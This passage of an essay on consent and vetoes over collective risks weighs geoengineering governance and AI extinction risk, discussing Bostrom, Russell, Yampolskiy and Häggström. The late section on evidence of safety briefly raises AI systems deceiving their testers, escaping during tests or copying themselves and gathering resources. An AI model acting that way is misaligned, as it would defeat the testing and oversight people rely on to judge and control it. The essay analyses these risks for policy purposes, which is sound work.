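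Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country has a reason to leave it to others. But spraying reflective particles might cost only about $8 billion a year, so a country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem because whichever country wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone else, including countries whose weather it would disrupt.

In his model, each person has a preferred amount of geoengineering. Each unit above it costs her λ, and each unit below it costs her 1 − λ. Suppose a fraction *q* of people want more than the present amount. Raising it by one small unit saves each of them 1 − λ and costs everyone else λ, so the increase reduces the total loss if

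*q*(1 − λ) > (1 − *q*)λ,

which simplifies to *q* > λ. The best rule is therefore to raise the amount only if at least a fraction λ of voters agree, and to lower it if at least 1 − λ agree. Weitzman suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much geoengineering is three times as bad as too little. This makes λ three-quarters, so an increase needs 75 percent of the votes but a decrease needs only 25 percent.

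Suppose 20 percent of the world's people want no cooling, 20 percent want 0.5°C, 35 percent want 1°C and 25 percent want 2°C. If nobody has done any spraying yet, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Cooling |
|---|---|
| Any country may act alone | 2°C |
| Simple majority | 1°C |
| Weitzman's rule | 0.5°C |
| Everyone has a veto | None |

Eighty percent of voters support the first half degree, but only 60 percent support the next. Under Weitzman's rule, the 20 percent who want none are slightly too few to block the first half degree.

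Weitzman proposes weighting each country's vote by its population. India and China each have between 17 and 18 percent of the world's people, so neither could block an increase alone, but together they could. Tuvalu, an island state of about 10,000 people, would have roughly one vote in 800,000, so it would have hardly any influence over whether to slow sea-level rise or whether to accept the dangers of the remedy.

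The model also assumes that each person loses the same amount from an extra unit of unwanted cooling, whether it spoils her holiday or destroys her crops. Weitzman describes his assumptions as very restrictive and admits that he has no good explanation for why countries would join. He also notes that too little geoengineering could sometimes be the greater danger. If the world had come to depend on a thick layer of particles, a quarter of the voters might be able to remove it and let temperatures jump. Such problems may become practical, since Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, reports growing investment in the field.

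### Vetoes held by states

The United Nations Security Council gives a veto to its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A substantive resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five vetoes it. If each member had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a good resolution, at least one of the five would block it 41 percent of the time. If all fifteen had a veto, the figure would be 79 percent.

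Real vetoes are rarely just honest mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union used its veto to keep new countries out of the United Nations, and that Russia and China later blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying the resolution would obstruct peace talks. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a vetoing state is defending its own interests or sincerely disagrees about the common good.

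The Council also shows that limiting the number of vetoes doesn't by itself give them to the people in most danger. Three-quarters of the world's people live in countries without a veto, and Syrian civilians could neither cast a veto nor overrule one. The usual argument for giving powerful states a veto is that they wouldn't take part without one. That may be a good reason for having the institution, but it has little to do with consent to risk.

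### Vetoes for the people most at risk

A veto could instead go to representatives of the people a danger would harm most. Hands Off Mother Earth's *HOME manifesto* (2025), for example, calls for respect for Indigenous Peoples' collective right to free, prior and informed consent and for their ethical stances against geoengineering. The campaign also wants an international ban on deployment, so it seems more interested in the power to refuse than in a way to get permission.

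The best evidence about group vetoes comes from countries divided by language, religion or ethnicity. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) describes Belgium's "alarm bell", which lets either the Dutch-speaking or the French-speaking group in parliament suspend a bill it thinks threatens its vital interests. The government then has 30 days to find a solution acceptable to both groups, and will almost certainly have to resign if it fails. The groups have rarely used this power. Similarly, a town might let representatives of the households nearest a proposed plant halt the project for a month, which would give the company a strong reason to discuss another site or better filters.

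Northern Ireland's experience was worse. Thirty members of its Assembly could sign a "petition of concern" that might require a proposal to win support across both communities. Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Some concerned matters like policing and justice or the Irish language, but 19 were about welfare reform and five about same-sex marriage. In 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only as a last resort and to state their reasons. They submitted none in the next two years, but in February 2022 the Democratic Unionist Party used a different power to bring down the executive.

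*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* recommends requiring a group to justify its veto in terms that others could reasonably accept, perhaps by appealing to human rights law. A court or a human rights commission might then review the justification. This would stop representatives of a plant's neighbours from using their veto to win an unrelated argument about taxes. But the neighbours would no longer have the final say on whether a danger was serious enough to refuse.

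Vetoes held by different groups can also conflict, as the villager's and the farmer's did over the ageing reservoir. If a layer of particles already protected one region's coast and weakened another region's rains, the first region could not have a veto over removing it while the second had a veto over keeping it.

### Can polluters refuse the remedy?

Some refusals seem to deserve less weight because of who is refusing. *Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that the requirement of consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal when those who refuse are primary contributors to the emissions driving the climate crisis.

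This argument is partly right. If a landowner floods a village and then forbids the villagers to cut a drain across his field, his refusal carries little weight, because he is using his right to keep other people in a danger he created. But the argument is weaker when the remedy would endanger the person who refuses. A court can make a careless driver pay for his victim's treatment, but it cannot make him take part in a risky medical trial, even if the trial might help the victim.

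States also differ from landowners because the people who caused the harm may not be the people the remedy would endanger. A high-emitting country contains infants, and poor people who have never owned a car. If its government loses the right to refuse, these people lose their protection too. It is also unclear which countries are the primary contributors. The United States has emitted the most carbon dioxide over time, China emits the most now, and Qatar emits far more per person than either.

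Even if these problems had answers, the argument would leave many vetoes in place. Suppose spraying might weaken the rains in a poor country that has emitted very little. That country would keep its veto, as would every country like it, and any one of them could stop the project for everyone. Overriding its refusal would require a reason unrelated to its emissions, such as the number of lives the spraying would save elsewhere.

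### When someone else holds the veto

Unlike separate residents, a delegate can hire engineers to check a company's figures and negotiate about where a plant should go before the company has settled on a site. Negotiating that early partly answers Hansson's complaint that informed consent leaves people to accept or reject ready-made proposals. The company also has to bargain with only one person instead of thousands.

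But a delegate can also trade the veto away. A government might accept a danger to its coastal villages in return for a loan or a trade agreement, in which case the treasury would gain while the villagers bore the risk. A resident who sells her own consent at least receives the payment herself, and can refuse if she thinks it too low. A delegate may also refuse on behalf of people who would have accepted.

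It can be hard to find anyone with the authority to speak for a community. *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* reports interviews in three countries about experiments that affect whole populations. A doctor in Bangladesh asked whether someone chosen to vote on a community's behalf would "actually represent the community."

People can sometimes authorise another person to decide for them. Wong mentions "broad consent", in which people agree in general to an arrangement for governing research, though he notes that whether this is genuine consent is controversial. A patient who appoints a proxy to make her medical decisions can choose someone who shares her values, and can dismiss him while she is still competent. A resident who voted against her district's delegate did not choose him and cannot dismiss him, so his agreement to the plant does not give the company her permission.

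## Does the risk of human extinction from AI justify an individual veto?

The veto objection defeats a right to refuse any risk, but someone could still defend a narrower principle, that it is wrong to expose people to a serious chance of human extinction without their consent. Among 8 billion people, somebody will certainly refuse. But the objection also depends on the premise that almost every activity exposes people to the risk in question, and hardly any activity carries a serious chance of killing everyone. The narrower principle would therefore forbid only a handful of projects, and people could still drive cars and burn coal.

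### How extinction differs from traffic

Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that only the United States and China can currently build them. A farmer in Kenya cannot endanger those companies' staff in a comparable way. The staff would also die if AI caused human extinction, so they are not sacrificing her to save themselves, but only they chose the gamble. Sharing the danger may not make them careful enough. The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, presumably because they disregard later generations.

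Blocking one technology also means giving up much less than blocking every risky act would. Stopping all traffic would deprive a town of ambulances, which the world can keep without ever building superintelligence. Yampolskiy would also keep narrow AI systems, each trained for one job, such as predicting how proteins fold. He thinks these could cure diseases one at a time.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects far more from superintelligence, including cures for all diseases and treatments that make old people young again. But he accepts that specialised AI might produce an anti-ageing treatment first, and that waiting much longer for superintelligence could then make sense. How much people would lose from a veto therefore depends heavily on what medicine can achieve without superintelligence.

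Finally, nobody can move away from extinction, and it would leave no survivors to pay compensation or change the rules.

In Hansson's terms, people have a prima facie right not to be exposed to this danger, and these differences weaken or remove most of the usual reasons for exposing them without their consent. But another reason might still override the right, so the differences alone do not show that each person has a veto.

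### Russian roulette without permission

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written a leading AI textbook, says the heads of AI companies are "playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission," according to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*. Fortune (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow this.

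The comparison recalls A, who wrongs the sleeping B by pulling the trigger even though the chamber is empty. If the comparison holds, a company wrongs people by exposing them to the risk, even if its AI turns out to be harmless. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires about 17 percent of the time. Russell cites higher estimates of extinction risk from two people who run AI companies, Dario Amodei (25 percent) and Elon Musk (30 percent). Someone who believes such a figure cannot claim to have thought the danger was negligible.

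However, A fired at B for fun, while the companies hope to cure diseases and make people richer. In New Delhi, Russell also blamed governments for failing to protect people. His criticism supports public regulation more directly than it supports a right for each person to stop the companies' work.

In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Yampolskiy asked, "Do 8 billion people agree to this experiment?" He was talking partly about jobs, but he also said that nobody can fully explain how these systems work, predict what a superintelligent one would decide, or control it. If he is right, it is hard to see how anyone could give informed consent. A company could have told the resident who agreed to "a warehouse" about the chlorine, but it could not tell anyone what a superintelligence would do. Even if all 8 billion people agreed, their consent might be invalid, which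 would make the right not to be exposed inalienable.

Valid consent probably does not require knowing how likely the harm is. The first volunteers to take a new drug do not know what it will do to them, and neither do their doctors. The volunteers can still validly consent if they understand how little anyone knows. Most adults can understand that something may kill them and that nobody can say how likely that is.

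Yampolskiy is also confident that general superintelligence, if someone builds it, will almost certainly cause human extinction. He compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a single fatal mistake. He told The Great Simplification that his estimate of a 99 percent chance of extinction reflects his view that safe superintelligence is impossible. People who knew that a project would almost certainly kill them would know enough to refuse it, and hardly anyone would need a theory of consent to condemn it. Consent matters more when the danger is uncertain and some people would accept the risk while others would not.

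### Eight billion vetoes

Even if each of the world's 8 billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000, so an individual veto amounts to a ban. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent might be "a bit much" even for him, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

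A ban might be right, so that objection is not decisive. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban. But if superintelligence is too dangerous to build, the danger is already a good reason for a ban, and the veto adds little. If research later made the danger small enough to be worth accepting, one person's refusal would still block the project.

A refusal also helps the person who makes it only if it binds everyone who could build the system. Suppose a careful American company would create a 5 percent chance of extinction, and a careless foreign rival would create a 10 percent chance if the American company stopped. Someone who could block only the American company would double her own risk by doing so. Bostrom lists work moving underground or to less cooperative states among the ways a pause could backfire.

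Yampolskiy agrees that a company that stops alone will be replaced. He wants the United States and China to make every developer stop together. When an interviewer suggested that China would otherwise build superintelligence first, he compared that reasoning to killing all your friends because someone else might do it. He is right that a rival's willingness to do wrong doesn't give a company permission to do the same. But his reply is less convincing if a careful company would make everyone safer by going first. A person at risk might then have good reason to want the company to continue, even though she never agreed to the risk.

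### Can a dying person veto the delay?

Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent most such deaths. His simplest calculation supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that success would give them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

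(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be one in three.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at such odds whenever possible, because waiting can make the launch safer. In his basic model of timing, people gain the most life expectancy by waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

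where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets the death rates at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, that would take a little over nine years. His more elaborate models allow for people who discount the future or value each extra year less than the last. These people should often wait longer, but usually not for decades.

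The basic model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths from old age evenly over time. With the actual death rate in the formula, the risk would have to fall to about 6 percent before launching made sense. If we simply count deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

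Still, delay does harm, mostly to the old and the sick. By the same formula, a patient with one year left to live should want a launch at any risk below about 90 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a success, so she loses no life expectancy by waiting while she stays that healthy. If she may veto the launch because it might kill her, the patient could claim a veto over the delay, since he will almost certainly die of it.

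The 20-year-old has a stronger claim than the patient. She did not cause his illness, but the launch would expose her to a danger she would not otherwise face. Similarly, a patient who needs a kidney has no veto over the law that stops a surgeon from taking yours. This argument again assumes that harming someone is worse than letting them die. A defender of the patient could answer that a ban does more than let him die, since it uses force to stop people who want to help him. The kidney law also uses force in this way, because the help would come at the expense of someone who has not agreed.

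The surgery analogy strengthens the case for asking people's permission. A surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are, and here the surgeon would be operating on 8 billion patients, including healthy ones who had said no. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, launching the AI to raise people's life expectancy would be paternalistic.

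Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom mentions that the risk in his calculation could represent the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then pass the test if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Anyone who objected to adding up the Swedish factory's costs and benefits should also object to this averaging.

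Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It considers only people alive now. He notes that when future generations are counted too, even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity if they made extinction less likely.

### How small a chance of extinction is acceptable?

The exception needs a minimum probability, because almost any act has some chance of ending the world. Häggström gives the example of crossing a street, which he thinks has a greater than one-in-10^30 chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He points out that wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. If any chance of extinction were enough for a veto, nobody could cross a street without everyone's permission. He would also not object to an AI model with a one-in-10^30 chance of ending civilisation.

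One way to express a limit on acceptable risk is the "Faust parameter", a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, described it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 percent. Häggström presents it slightly differently, as the extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development.

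Aaronson also put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. This estimate of the danger matches his Faust parameter, which is the amount of danger he would accept. In a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that "the least I can do is update", because they had seen further ahead than he had. Someone can become much more worried about AI without changing their Faust parameter. If Aaronson's estimate of the danger rose to 10 percent and his limit stayed at 2 percent, he would have to oppose a project he had once accepted.

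A Faust parameter is the highest risk that one person would accept. Aaronson's is 2 percent, which may mean he would consent to a 2 percent risk, but his consent doesn't permit a company to impose that risk on someone whose limit is one in a million.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ. This chance first falls below one half at the 35th release, to about 49.3 percent. Several companies release models, so 35 releases might not take long. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2 percent, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

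The risks from different releases are probably not independent. If the same safety method either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the total risk is lower than this calculation suggests, and each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. But this evidence is weaker if each model is more capable than the last, because the harmlessness of a model that cannot escape human control is little evidence that a model that can escape will be harmless.

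Experts also disagree about how large the risk is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstated those risks. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are a rough guide. Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from almost zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Yampolskiy). In August 2025, Häggström put the risk well into double-digit percentages.

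If each person's own estimate of the risk determined whether she had a veto, anyone frightened enough would have one. If officials set a single estimate instead, they would have to choose between experts who disagree widely. These problems make it hard to say when an individual veto would apply, and hard for a company to claim that it has shown the risk to be small.

### Which kind of veto?

The most literal version of the exception gives each person an absolute right to refuse any extinction risk above some limit. Russell's comparison with roulette supports this version best, because B's right against A does not depend on how other people feel about the game. It also explains why people could complain that a company had wronged them even if no harm resulted. But an absolute right would let one person block a project that created a small risk of extinction in order to prevent a larger one.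 A ban on excessively dangerous projects would protect people just as well and could be lifted once the danger had passed.

A strong presumption would be more flexible. Developers could not build the system until they had shown that the risk was very small, or that building it was safer than not building it. People who refused would not need to give reasons, but good enough evidence could override their refusal. Häggström similarly thinks that developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they deploy a system. The three differences between AI and traffic all support a strong presumption, since they remove the ordinary justifications for imposing a risk. The disagreement among experts also supports it, because a company has not shown that a risk is very small if well-informed people still think it may be very large.

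OpenAI's report on its 2023 model GPT-4 shows how demanding the presumption would be. According to Häggström, the report judged GPT-4 "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that more research was needed. GPT-4 did not destroy anything, but that judgment was weak evidence for releasing a model if there was a serious question about whether it could cause extinction.

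It is unclear what stronger evidence would look like. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model might deceive the people testing it. Yampolskiy adds that a capable enough system could escape during the tests, so developers might have to make their case before they train it.

Tests can expose a very dangerous AI system, but passing them may do little to show that a system is safe. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a risk *r* of causing catastrophe fails each test with probability *r*. If the risk stayed the same, a system with an 80 percent risk would pass five tests only about once in 3,000 attempts, but one with a 10 percent risk would pass all five 59 percent of the time. If researchers cannot find better evidence of safety than such tests, the presumption will work like a ban, although a scientific advance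 could lift it.

Someone also has to judge the evidence and enforce the decision. A third version of the exception therefore gives the veto to institutions, such as a national licensing agency, or the American and Chinese governments acting under a treaty. Russell's complaint about governments supports this version, as does the need to stop every developer at once. Institutions can also consider the dying patient, who has no right to endanger everyone else but has a strong interest in a cure.

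Bostrom sees some promise in a limited agreement of this kind. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. He is more worried about broader bans. A national ban with a military exemption could drive the work into secret programmes, and a worldwide ban might require oppressive enforcement. A ban could also become permanent by accident, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

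These dangers are good reasons to design the institutions carefully, with regular reviews and a way to lift the halt, but they do not seem serious enough to leave the decision to the companies. The best case for an exception therefore supports a strong presumption against creating the risk, with institutions that can enforce it, but not an individual veto. As with an ordinary vote, though, an institution's approval would not mean that the people who objected had consented.

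### Engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons

A presumption based on these features must apply to any risk that has them, not just AI. Yampolskiy accepts this. His general rule is not to create things that people cannot control or that could kill many people, and he would also stop gain-of-function experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous.

These experiments resemble advanced AI in most relevant ways. The researchers endanger the public without facing a similar risk from the public, and society could give up the experiments more easily than cars. But an engineered virus would probably leave survivors, because people can isolate themselves and doctors can develop vaccines. The survivors could then compensate bereaved families and close the laboratory. Even so, it would be strange to demand overwhelming evidence of safety from a project that might kill everyone but hardly any from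 one that might kill a billion people. It makes more sense for the presumption against a project to grow stronger as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse.

Nuclear weapons are a less straightforward case because they already exist. A person who made her own government disarm might be in more danger if hostile governments kept their weapons. Supporters of deterrence would add that nuclear weapons help prevent wars. Their argument may sometimes justify keeping existing weapons until everyone can disarm together, but it does not show that people in countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to the danger. Those people have much the same complaint as the Kenyan farmer has about AI.

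The first nuclear test is a closer parallel. Before the test in July 1945, some doubt remained about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, examined the question and thought this very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know it then. The project was secret, so nobody outside it could refuse. Its leaders could have argued, as Bostrom does about AI, that delay would lead to more deaths. Under a strong presumption, they would have had to show that preventing those deaths justified going ahead before doing the further work.
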